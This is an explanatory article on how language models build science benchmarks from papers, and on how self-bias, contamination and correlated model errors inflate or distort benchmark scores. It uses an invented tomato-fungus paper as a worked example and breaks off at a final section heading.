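# Circularity and contamination in AI benchmarks built from published papers

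## How a language model turns papers into a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks of scientific knowledge are now built from published papers. The builders give a paper to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the model writes exam questions and answers about it. Other language models then take the test, sometimes along with the model that wrote it.

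Using a language model to write benchmark questions from papers can raise scores for reasons that have little to do with scientific ability. A model may do unusually well on questions that it or a closely related model wrote, which makes the test partly circular. Most of the papers were also public before the questions were written, so the models being tested may have trained on them, a problem called contamination.

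### Why builders automate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level any model has reached, that the test can no longer distinguish them. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is one example. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a run in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, gives the new model's score on a corrected version as 98%.

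Writing a new test by hand to replace one that is no longer useful takes a lot of expert time. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It drew on nearly 1,000 specialists and a prize pool of $500,000. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and human reviewers then assessed those questions. The public test has 2,500 questions.

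Few research groups can pay for that. *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues, 2025) calls manual work in specialised fields "prohibitively expensive" and slow to update. In *EAIRA*, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) automated a climate test partly because climate scientists were already overcommitted. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that human writers may run short of hard enough questions as models overtake people at more tasks.

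Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but the June 2026 update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of them.

### One paper, step by step

This section explains the procedure using an invented paper. In March 2024, three botanists post "Warm soil ends the benefit of a root fungus in tomato". They grow tomato seedlings with and without a fungus that lives on the roots. The fungus raises the seedlings' phosphorus uptake by 30% at 18 °C but makes no difference at 28 °C. The botanists find that the fungus survives at 28 °C, which rules out the obvious guess in their introduction, that heat kills it. Instead, the warm plants pass less sugar to the fungus, and adding sugar to the soil restores the benefit.

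In June 2025, an imaginary team decides to build a plant-science benchmark to compare three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each from a different developer. The team picks Birch to write the questions.

**Choosing papers.** Builders usually select papers by subject and by whether they may legally copy them. Gokdemir and colleagues took 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts from a keyword search on cancer and radiation biology. The pipeline in *CovertComBench* (2026), a test on concealed wireless communication, checks the papers for contamination at this stage, before any question exists. One method compares texts by their words and another by their meaning. The tomato paper matches the imaginary team's keywords, so the team includes it.

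**Extracting text.** Software converts each PDF to plain text, which most builders then split into chunks that a model can handle at once. Gokdemir and colleagues ended up with 173,318 chunks, nearly eight per document. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) starts from textbooks and keeps whole chapters together. Conversion often loses figures, tables and headings, so *PaperArena* (2025) uses a parser that preserves them.

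Where a paper is split can matter a great deal. If one chunk of the tomato paper holds only the introduction, Birch gets the guess about dead fungus without the experiments that refuted it.

**Writing the questions and the key.** The model that writes the questions is the question writer (papers call it the generator). It normally writes the answer key as well, meaning the answers that the benchmark counts as correct, whether or not they are. For a multiple-choice test it also supplies distractors, which are wrong options that ought to look plausible. The number of questions varies: Cappello and colleagues asked for five per astronomy article, while the pipeline in *WildSci* (2026) produces three per paper, each with a rationale. Builders commonly tell the model to make every question stand on its own, with no "according to the study". From the chunk that contains the experiments, Birch writes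 this:

> A root fungus raises phosphorus uptake in tomato seedlings at 18 °C but not at 28 °C. What best explains this difference?
>
> (A) Heat kills the fungus.
> (B) The warm plant supplies the fungus with less sugar.
> (C) Phosphorus binds more tightly to warm soil.
> (D) Warm seedlings need less phosphorus.

Birch marks B as the correct answer, which leaves A, C and D as distractors. If it had read only the introduction, it could easily have marked A. The benchmark would then have given a point to every model that wrongly answered that heat kills the fungus.

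Builders discard many of the draft questions, for very different reasons. Gokdemir and colleagues used a second prompt to rate each question from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and accuracy. They set a cut-off of 7 and kept 16,680 of 173,318 questions, fewer than one in ten. *WildSci* has several models vote on each question and drops it if most of them choose an "unanswerable" option.

Other filters remove questions that are too easy. For *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered all the draft questions. The builders discarded any multiple-choice question that both models got right, to reduce the number that a model could answer from its training alone. A filter model is one whose answers determine which drafts are kept. The imaginary team uses a simpler method. It has Birch rate its own draft, and keeps the question after Birch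 gives it an 8.

**Collecting answers.** The builders now give the question to each answering model, meaning each model they want to score. In a closed-book test, the model has neither the paper nor web search. In other designs, the model is given the source. *ResearchQA* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can answer questions about a paper and cite the right passages in it. The tomato question is closed-book. Alder and Birch choose B, and Cedar chooses A.

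**Grading.** A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing their letters with the key. Free-form answers need a grader, a model that judges whether an answer is right or good. *ResearchQA* includes one, and Gokdemir and colleagues used one even for multiple choice. In this example, comparing letters is enough, and Alder and Birch get a point each.

### Where one model can take two parts

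This procedure allows the model being tested to perform other steps as well. A model's earlier exposure to the paper can also affect the benchmark well before anyone collects an answer.

| Step | How an answering model or its relative can take part | How earlier exposure to the paper matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing papers | Rarely takes part | The choice settles whether the test rests on old, widely copied papers or on new ones |
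| Extracting text | May transcribe pages, with little effect on scores | Hardly at all |
| Writing questions and key | Chooses the topic, the wording and the answer that counts | The writer may add facts from its training that the chunk does not contain |
| Filtering | May approve its own drafts, or remove the questions it gets right | A filter model that trained on the paper gets more drafts right, which changes what survives |
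| Collecting answers | Takes the test | The model may recall the finding instead of working it out |
| Grading | May judge its own answers or a relative's | The grader may rely on what it absorbed in training instead of on the key |

Several published benchmarks have this kind of overlap. Cappello and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 4,425 questions from 885 astronomy review articles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models tested on them. GPT-4 wrote the questions for their climate test, and GPT-4o was one of the models that answered them. People wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but OpenAI's o3-mini graded the answers, including those from other OpenAI models.

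Excluding the model that wrote the questions is an obvious remedy, but it can leave related models in the comparison, as with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models from one developer, or derived from one another, form a model family and can share training data or methods. *SurgiQ* (Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical benchmark drawn mostly from textbooks, with a tenth of the questions from papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the facts, wrote the questions, verified the answers and filtered the drafts. The team acknowledged a "potential circularity concern" and, as one of its precautions, scored only models outside the Gemini line. However, the 35 models it scored included several from the Gemma line. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so how well the precaution worked depends on how much the two lines have in common.

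Self-bias is how much better a model does on questions it wrote than its standing on independent questions would predict.

### Two kinds of contamination

Contamination usually means that the benchmark was included in the training data. Cappello and colleagues define it this way, and Stanford HAI uses the word in much the same way. This definition is incomplete for a test made from papers, so it is useful to distinguish two kinds. Item contamination means that the benchmark's own questions or answers were in the training data. Source contamination means that the training data included the paper a question was based on, or another text that reports that paper's findings.

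The tomato paper shows how the second can happen without the first. Every model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. Alder's is December 2024. Birch wrote the question in June 2025, so if the developer's date is right, Alder cannot have trained on it. But the paper had been online since March 2024. Suppose a gardening magazine also ran a story in summer 2024 with the line "in hot ground, tomatoes stop feeding their fungal partner". Alder may have chosen B because it trained on the paper or on that line.

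The magazine's line is a semantic duplicate, a training text that has the same content as a test question in different words. It shares hardly any wording with Birch's question, so searching the training data for copied phrases would miss it.

Conversely, if the team posts its benchmark in July 2025, a later model may train on a web page that lists the question with its answer, but not on the paper itself.

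It would be odd to accuse Alder of cheating, since a botanist who had read the paper would also have chosen B. Alder's earlier exposure to the paper matters if the builders make a held-out claim, which is a claim that a score reflects ability on material the model did not see in training. For example, if they say that Alder can explain results that are new to it, the exposure undermines the evidence from this question. The exposure is no objection if they say only that Alder can state findings in plant science.

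Builders often keep questions secret to support a claim that they are held out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held out the other 20. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, which its builders use to check whether models have adapted to the public one. Secrecy protects against item contamination, but it works less well for questions made from papers, because the source papers are still online.

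### Inflated scores and distorted rankings

How much circularity and contamination matter depends on what the reader wants from the scores. Suppose that Alder would get 70%, Birch 60% and Cedar 50% on questions free of both problems.

Now suppose all three trained on the same open-access papers and each gains 10 points, bringing the scores to 80%, 70% and 60%. Someone who only wants the best of the three still picks Alder, but someone who wants to know whether Cedar is good enough to use gets a misleading answer. The test will also saturate sooner because the scores start closer to the top.

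Suppose instead that only Birch's score rises, by 12 points, because Birch wrote the questions. The results are 70%, 72% and 50%, so Birch now leads, and anyone choosing by the ranking picks the wrong model.

Yuan and colleagues use a relative score that helps to separate these cases. They divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test:

relative score = *K* × *s* / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)

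Here *s* is the model's own score, *K* is the number of reference models, and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are their scores. With Alder and Cedar as the references, Birch's relative score on the clean questions is 60/60, or 1.0. If every model gains 10 points, Birch's relative score is 70/70, still 1.0. If only Birch gains, by 12 points, its relative score is 72/60, or 1.2.

The measure only approximately cancels a rise shared by all models. When Alder, Birch and Cedar each gain 10 points, Alder's relative score against the other two falls from 1.27 to 1.23, because adding the same amount to unequal scores changes their ratio.

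Circularity and contamination can each distort rankings or raise every model's score. If only Cedar's developer had licensed a publisher's archive, source contamination would favour Cedar. If Birch habitually made the correct option easy to spot, all three models could score higher. The team cannot tell which of these has happened from the results on Birch's questions alone. It also needs scores for the same three models on comparable questions that Birch had no part in writing.

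## How much a model gains on questions it wrote

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias in seven models by comparing each model's scores on questions it wrote with its scores on human-written ones. On average, the models scored higher on their own questions, mainly because they made mistakes in the answer keys and repeated them when they took the test.

The gain may be different on benchmarks built from papers, because the model writing the questions can take the answers from the text. The evidence for these benchmarks is more limited. One direct comparison found no gain. An earlier report also found none, but its check could not have detected a gain of a few points.

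### The measurement

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with 50 questions per subtopic. They followed a procedure called BenchMaker, which gives the model a description of the test but no source text, so the model has to invent each question and work out the answer itself. All seven models then took all of these tests and two written by humans: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

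Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because some models write easier questions than others. Yuan and colleagues therefore use relative scores, *s*/*r*, where *s* is the model's score and *r* is the reference models' average on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between two of them:

self-bias = *s*(own) / *r*(own) − *s*(human) / *r*(human)

"Own" marks the test that the model wrote, and "human" marks the human-written one.

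Suppose a model scores 70% on questions it wrote, and the reference models average 60% on them. Its relative score is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.167. On the human-written test, it scores 66% and the reference models average 62%, so its relative score is about 1.065. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, about 0.10.

This 0.10 is a difference between two ratios, not ten percentage points. Without self-bias, the model would have kept its relative score of 1.06 on its own test and scored about 64%. It scored 70%, so it gained about 6 points. The gain in points is the self-bias times the reference models' average score, so a self-bias of 0.10 adds about 8 points on an easier test where those models average 80%.

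The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 70%, those figures would correspond to gains of about 7 and 4 percentage points.

The gain depends on the set-up. In later runs, Yuan and colleagues drew the reference models at random from a pool of sixteen and added a test of common-sense reasoning. The average gains were 0.12 for mathematics, 0.08 for language understanding and 0.11 for common sense. With AttrPrompt, a simpler way of writing the questions, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.14.

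Gains this large can easily change a ranking. In machine translation, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that each model came first on the benchmark it had both written and graded.

### Wrong keys, topics and wording

Yuan and colleagues looked for three causes and ran a separate experiment for each.

To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, the researchers kept the human-written questions but replaced the human key with the tested model's own answers. To isolate the effect of topic choice, they used the tested model's questions but had a different model reword them and write the key. To isolate the effect of wording, they kept the human-written questions and key but had the tested model rephrase the questions.

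| Cause | What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Topic choice | The questions, reworded by another model | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wording | The phrasing | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, so the published percentages are shares of their sum. In mathematics, wrong answer keys account for 0.092, which is 67% of the sum but 89% of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured directly.

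Some excess is unsurprising because the causes can overlap. A model can gain only one point per question, so if it already gains that point through a shared mistake, familiar wording cannot add another. The wrong-key experiment also used competition problems written by people, and a model may make more mistakes on those than on problems it invents. The exact split is therefore unreliable, but wrong keys were by far the largest cause in both subjects.

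Another weakness of the topic figure is that it may include some of the wrong-key effect. Yuan and colleagues considered it impractical to have people reword and answer so many questions, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini. Two of the seven question writers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as they do, its answer key contains errors that favour them. The wrong-key figure does not have this problem, because its baseline is the original human key.

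### Can the human-written tests serve as a yardstick?

The formula assumes that a model's score on the human-written test shows its true standing. But MATH has been public since 2021, and a model trained on its questions would score unusually high. Subtracting that inflated score would make the model's self-bias look too small, or even negative.

Yuan and colleagues think this happened. Some models did relatively worse on most of the model-written tests than on the human-written one. To find out why, they used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of many models on newly generated questions. A score far above the prediction suggests contamination. ConStat flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in mathematics. In language understanding, it flagged four of the seven models, adding GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to those two.

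This is weaker support than it seems. ConStat flags models that do better on the human-written test than their results on generated questions predict, which is almost the same pattern Yuan and colleagues were trying to explain. A model could show this pattern without any contamination if it does well on competition problems but has trouble with the phrasing of generated questions.

Either way, the self-bias of an individual model is hard to trust. The average is more robust, for a simple mathematical reason. In the first experiment, the seven question writers were also the seven reference models. Their relative scores on any one test must therefore average exactly 1. If two of them had trained on MATH, their relative scores would go up and the other five would go down by the same total. The human-written test therefore drops out of the average:

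average self-bias = (average relative score on own questions) − 1

So contamination of MATH cannot have produced the 0.103.

Differences in difficulty could have contributed to it, however. Dividing by the reference average corrects for the fact that some tests are easier, but scores also bunch together on an easy test and spread out on a hard one. Imagine a strong model and a weak model, neither of which has any self-bias. On every test, the strong model's odds of answering correctly are about 2.25 times the weak model's. The strong model writes a hard test and the weak model writes an easy one:

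| Test | Strong model | Weak model | Relative scores (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 80% | 64% | 1.11, 0.89 |
| The strong model's | 60% | 40% | 1.20, 0.80 |
| The weak model's | 93% | 85% | 1.04, 0.96 |

The formula gives the strong model a self-bias of 0.09 and the weak model 0.07, although neither gained anything from having written the questions. If stronger models tend to write harder tests, part of the 0.103 could be the same artefact. The wrong-key figure is less exposed to this problem, because every model in that experiment answered the same human-written questions, and it is the study's best evidence that the effect is real.

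### When the answer comes from an article

BenchMaker poorly represents benchmarks built from papers because the models that wrote its questions had no papers to work from. Every answer key came from the model's existing knowledge or reasoning.

Suppose Birch's training has led it to answer, wrongly, that warm soil kills root fungi. If the team asks Birch for a question about root fungi without giving it a source, it will mark "heat kills the fungus" as correct. When it later takes the test, it will give the same wrong answer and get a point. If the team instead gives Birch the botanists' experiments from the tomato paper, it will mark the answer about sugar as correct. When it then takes the test closed-book, it may still give its old answer and lose the point.

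Supplying an article should therefore remove much of the largest cause of self-bias. It will not remove all of it, because a model can misread a passage in a way that fits what it learned in training. The article can also be wrong or out of date, but such errors give the model that wrote the questions no obvious advantage.

The effects of topic and wording would remain. Together they came to 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding, or gains of about 4 points and 1 point on a test where the reference models average 80%. To show that a benchmark made from articles has no self-bias, a study would have to be able to detect gains that small.

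The 4,425 astronomy questions that Cappello and colleagues describe were written by Gemini 1.5 Pro for a project called AstroMLab. For *AstroMLab 1*, Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used source articles published in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics* between 1963 and 2023. They had noticed that Gemini tended to make the correct option the longest, so they told it to keep the four options about equal in length. The correct option is still clearly the longest in one of the three sample questions that accompany their description.

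Ting and colleagues concluded that the questions "do not visibly favor Gemini models" because Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than models they considered equivalent. It scored 77.6%, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o, 82.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 85.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The test's 4,425 questions were enough to keep the random error in a score between 0.6 and 0.8 points, but the check lacked a second score for Gemini, on astronomy questions from another source. If Gemini would have scored 74.6% on such questions and gained 3 points from having written the test, it would still have scored 77.6%, below the other three.

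The check works only if Gemini should have matched those models in astronomy, and the paper gives two reasons to doubt that. Ting and colleagues say they chose Gemini because it could read a whole article at once, even though it was not the best at answering astronomy questions from memory. They also found that models with similar general ability differed by as much as 15 points on this test, so general ability cannot predict a model's astronomy score to within a few points.

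Their result does make a very large gain unlikely. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had gained more than 7 points, its score without that gain would be below the 70.4% that GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored.

A smaller gain could still change how models rank. In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used the same questions to test language models that they had trained further on astronomy papers. Their best model scored 76.0%, and they presented it as starting to rival leading models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 77.6%. If 2 points of Gemini's score came from self-bias, its corrected score would be 75.6%, below that of their model.

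**Industrial engineering.** *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that AstroMLab lacked. Its benchmark has 43,282 questions drawn from research papers, industrial standards and textbooks. Qwen-Plus wrote all of them, under instructions to base the answers only on the supplied text. Because Qwen models were also taking the test, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the source texts, with the same instructions. Twelve models answered both versions.

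The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten models scored 0.5 points higher on Qwen's. The net effect for the Qwen models was −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.1). Qwen's authorship may therefore have raised their scores by about a point or lowered them by several, but a gain of 3 or 4 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

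This is the most relevant measurement so far for benchmarks made from papers, but it is narrow. It covers only one family of question writers because no Claude model took the test. The version of Qwen-Plus that answered the questions was newer than the one in the main evaluation. Both question writers worked from the same texts, so the comparison mostly leaves out any advantage from choosing familiar topics. This omission matters less for benchmarks where people choose the papers.

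Self-bias is hard to detect in *ResearchQA* because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 6,211 questions, which it based on 494 papers, and decided which sections of each paper an answer should cite. Eight models then answered a sample of 100 questions with access to the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first overall, but a Gemini model also did part of the grading.

At first glance, the separate measures suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained from writing the questions. It and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places for citing the required sections, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had chosen. But it came only fifth on a measure that the question writer can't influence, which checks whether the passages a model quotes appear in the paper.

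At least part of this could come from how many passages a model cites, rather than from its having written the questions. A model that cites many passages will hit more of the required sections by chance, but more of its citations will also be irrelevant. This explanation fits Gemini 3 Flash, which had the lowest share of relevant citations of all eight models. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well, since that model came third on the same measure. Testing the models on questions another model wrote about the same papers would help show whether the explanation is right.

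### Keys from software and keys that people checked

If wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, self-bias should shrink when something other than the question writer determines the correct answers. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow a rough test, and their results conflict.

*SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules a software package uses to state which versions of other packages it accepts. Language models proposed many of the questions, but software worked out the answers. No model did significantly better on questions proposed by its own developer's models. The Claude models scored about 3 points higher on questions from Claude models, which could easily be chance. Each comparison used only 60 questions from a model's own family and 120 from other families, so a gap would have to reach roughly 12 points to be statistically significant.

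Gemini scored significantly lower on questions from its own model family (70.0%) than on questions from other models (83.9%). These are raw scores, and Gemini may have written harder questions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that writing the questions put it at a disadvantage.

*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps. Its benchmark asks models to interpret sarcastic or playful comments from Chinese social media. Eight recent models wrote multiple-choice questions about the comments, and all eight answered them. Human annotators reviewed the drafts, rejected about a quarter and confirmed the correct answers for the rest. GPT-5.5 still scored 97% on its own questions and only 63% on those from other models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% and 60%.

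These gaps also mix self-bias with difficulty. GPT-5.5 wrote fairly easy questions, on which the other seven models averaged 78%. There is no human-written test here to compare with, but a measure from Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, does not need one. Their "bias factor" compares a model's lead over the average on its own questions with its usual lead on everyone else's:

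bias factor = (lead on own questions) − (average lead on other writers' questions)

A lead is the model's score minus the average score of all the models on the same questions. GPT-5.5 led the average by 16.6 points on its own questions and trailed it by 6.0 points on the others, so its bias factor is 22.6 points. Applying the formula to the scores that Hong and colleagues published gives these results:

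| Model | Score on its own questions | Other seven models' average on those questions | Bias factor, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 45% | +33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 53% | +27 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 81% | 53% | +24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 78% | +23 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88% | 68% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 87% | +10 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 96% | 93% | −12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32% | 70% | −25 |

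The average gain is about 13 points, larger than the gains that Yuan and colleagues found. Qwen 3.5's value is negative, probably because of a ceiling effect. It was the strongest model on other writers' questions, but the other models averaged 93% on the questions it wrote, which left almost no room for its usual lead.

Ambiguity in the comments is a more plausible explanation for gains of 20 or 30 points here than wrong keys. When Hong and colleagues had people answer 300 randomly chosen questions, the answers matched the key 91% of the time. The model that writes a question builds the options around its own reading of a comment, and annotators may accept that reading as reasonable even if another is also defensible. When the same model takes the test, it is likely to read the comment the same way.

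Some results are odd enough to need replication. Kimi K2.6 scored 32% on its own questions, and every other model scored far higher on the same questions. A small Qwen model, with nine billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5 by 18 points on questions from other writers.

Maheshwari and colleagues' own measurements were much smaller. They tested six models on tasks such as working out what a customer wants or finding names in a text, and the average bias factors were mostly within a few points of zero. They concluded that small models favour their own data slightly and large ones do not, but their figures barely support this. GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini, and both Llama models had negative averages. The most extreme average they reported, −0.095 for Llama-3-70B, appears to be a mistake, because it is the sum of the model's six values rather than their mean, which is −0.016.

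A model can even be at a disadvantage on questions it helped write, if the aim was to make them hard. For *MicroVQA*, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped rewrite the questions to make them harder. All models then did worse, but those two and their smaller versions lost the most. The builders put the extra loss at less than 10 points of relative accuracy.

For benchmarks made from papers, the gain may depend a lot on the kind of question. If the paper states the answer, as it does for the tomato question, the case resembles *IndustrialKnowEval*, where Wang and colleagues found no gain. But some builders also ask what a result implies or which experiment should come next. The paper may not settle these questions, in which case the answer key depends on the question writer's judgement, and the larger gains that Hong and colleagues found are a more relevant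 warning.

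## Shared errors between the answer key and the answering model

Wrong answer keys accounted for most of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured, because models that write questions tend to repeat their own mistakes when answering them. A wrong key also marks correct answers wrong and gives a point to any other model that makes the same mistake.

The size of the effect depends on how many keys are wrong and how often each model repeats the errors. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key. On the other questions, a model earns points by answering correctly. On the wrongly keyed ones, it earns points only by giving the same wrong answer as the key. With P standing for probability:

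measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × P(correct when the key is right) + *e* × P(same wrong answer when the key is wrong)

True accuracy counts correct answers on all the questions:

true accuracy = (1 − *e*) × P(correct when the key is right) + *e* × P(correct when the key is wrong)

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the inflation:

inflation = *e* × [P(same wrong answer when the key is wrong) − P(correct when the key is wrong)]

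Wrong answer keys lower a model's measured score below its true accuracy if, on the questions with wrong keys, the model answers correctly more often than it repeats the key's error.

Suppose Birch writes a test of 1,000 questions and gets 120 of the keys wrong, so *e* is 0.12. Birch and an equally able rival then take the test. Each correctly answers 80% of the 880 rightly keyed questions (704) and 20% of the 120 wrongly keyed ones (24), so both have a true accuracy of 72.8%. But Birch repeats its own error on 70% of the wrongly keyed questions, which earns it 84 points and raises its measured accuracy to 78.8%. The rival happens to give the same wrong answers on 30% of them, which earns it 36 points and a measured accuracy of 74.0%.

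The gap of 4.8 points is *e* times the difference between the two repeat rates, or 0.12 × 0.40. It therefore shrinks in proportion to *e*:

| Share of wrong keys | True accuracy of both | Birch's measured accuracy | Rival's measured accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 72.8% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 4.8 |
| 6% | 76.4% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 2.4 |
| 3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 78.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 79.4% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 0.4 |

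True accuracy rises in the table because the calculation assumes the builders replace faulty questions with ordinary, easier ones. If they corrected the keys instead, true accuracy would stay at 72.8%, but the gap would be the same.

An *e* of 0.12 is realistic for some tests. Yuan and colleagues had o3-mini check keys that their seven models had written without any source text. It judged 12.3% of them wrong on average, from 7.3% for QwQ-32B to 18.1% for Qwen-Plus. These figures are rough, since o3-mini makes mistakes too. Human reviewers have found far fewer errors in some other model-written tests. For *MIRROR* (2026), one of the builders checked 420 items and found one genuine labelling error. For *BenchBench* (2026), at least one of two raters found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 items, or 3.4%.

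Yuan and colleagues also proved that models should, on average, agree with their own keys more than with other models' keys. Suppose that Birch, asked the tomato question repeatedly, gives dead fungus as the cause 70% of the time and a shortage of sugar 30% of the time, while Alder does the reverse. Two answers from Birch match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, and the same is true of Alder. An answer from Birch matches one from Alder with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The advantage disappears only if all the models have the same probability distribution over answers. Because the proof covers the average, there can be individual exceptions. A model that varies between two answers may match a model that consistently gives one of them more often than it matches itself.

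### Relatives and rivals

The formula also applies when a different model wrote the key. The answering model gains in the same way if it tends to make the same mistakes as that model, whether the two are close relatives or come from different companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

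On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random wrong answers would match 13% of the time, and the models' matched 42%.

Shared developers and architectures explained some of this agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement when both models were wrong, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6. On HELM, the same-company figure was only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong option 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly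 stated connection between them.

These rates cover only the questions that the second model gets wrong, so they must be multiplied by how often it is wrong before they go into the formula. In the worked example, the rival is wrong on 80% of the wrongly keyed questions. If it picks the key's option 60% of the time when it is wrong, as on HELM, it repeats the error on 48% of the wrongly keyed questions instead of 30%, and its score rises by 3.4 points instead of 1.2. With HELM's same-company figure, a model from the question writer's own company would gain only about 0.2 points more. With the Hugging Face figures, sharing both a company and an architecture would add about 1.4 points.

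Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Imagine two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.14/0.35, or about 0.4. Zero means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means identical answers. (The published version uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of its single answer.)

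Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Those models are now old, but a more recent experiment also found correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. The experiment tested judgement rather than scientific knowledge, and it did not identify the cause of the correlations.

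Some of the agreement in such studies has causes other than shared false beliefs. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. Models may also favor the same letter when they guess, although *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced most of that pattern among 24 models to one very small model.

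Faulty questions are a more awkward problem, because two models that correctly reject a wrong key appear to have made the same mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. On one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. Two of that question's options were also cut short. For *BioEVAL* (2026), experts reviewed the bioengineering questions that were hardest for models and blamed many failures on ambiguous wording or a second defensible answer.

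However, faulty keys probably do not explain most of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities and found that they tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.

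### Why a different company's model is only a partial remedy

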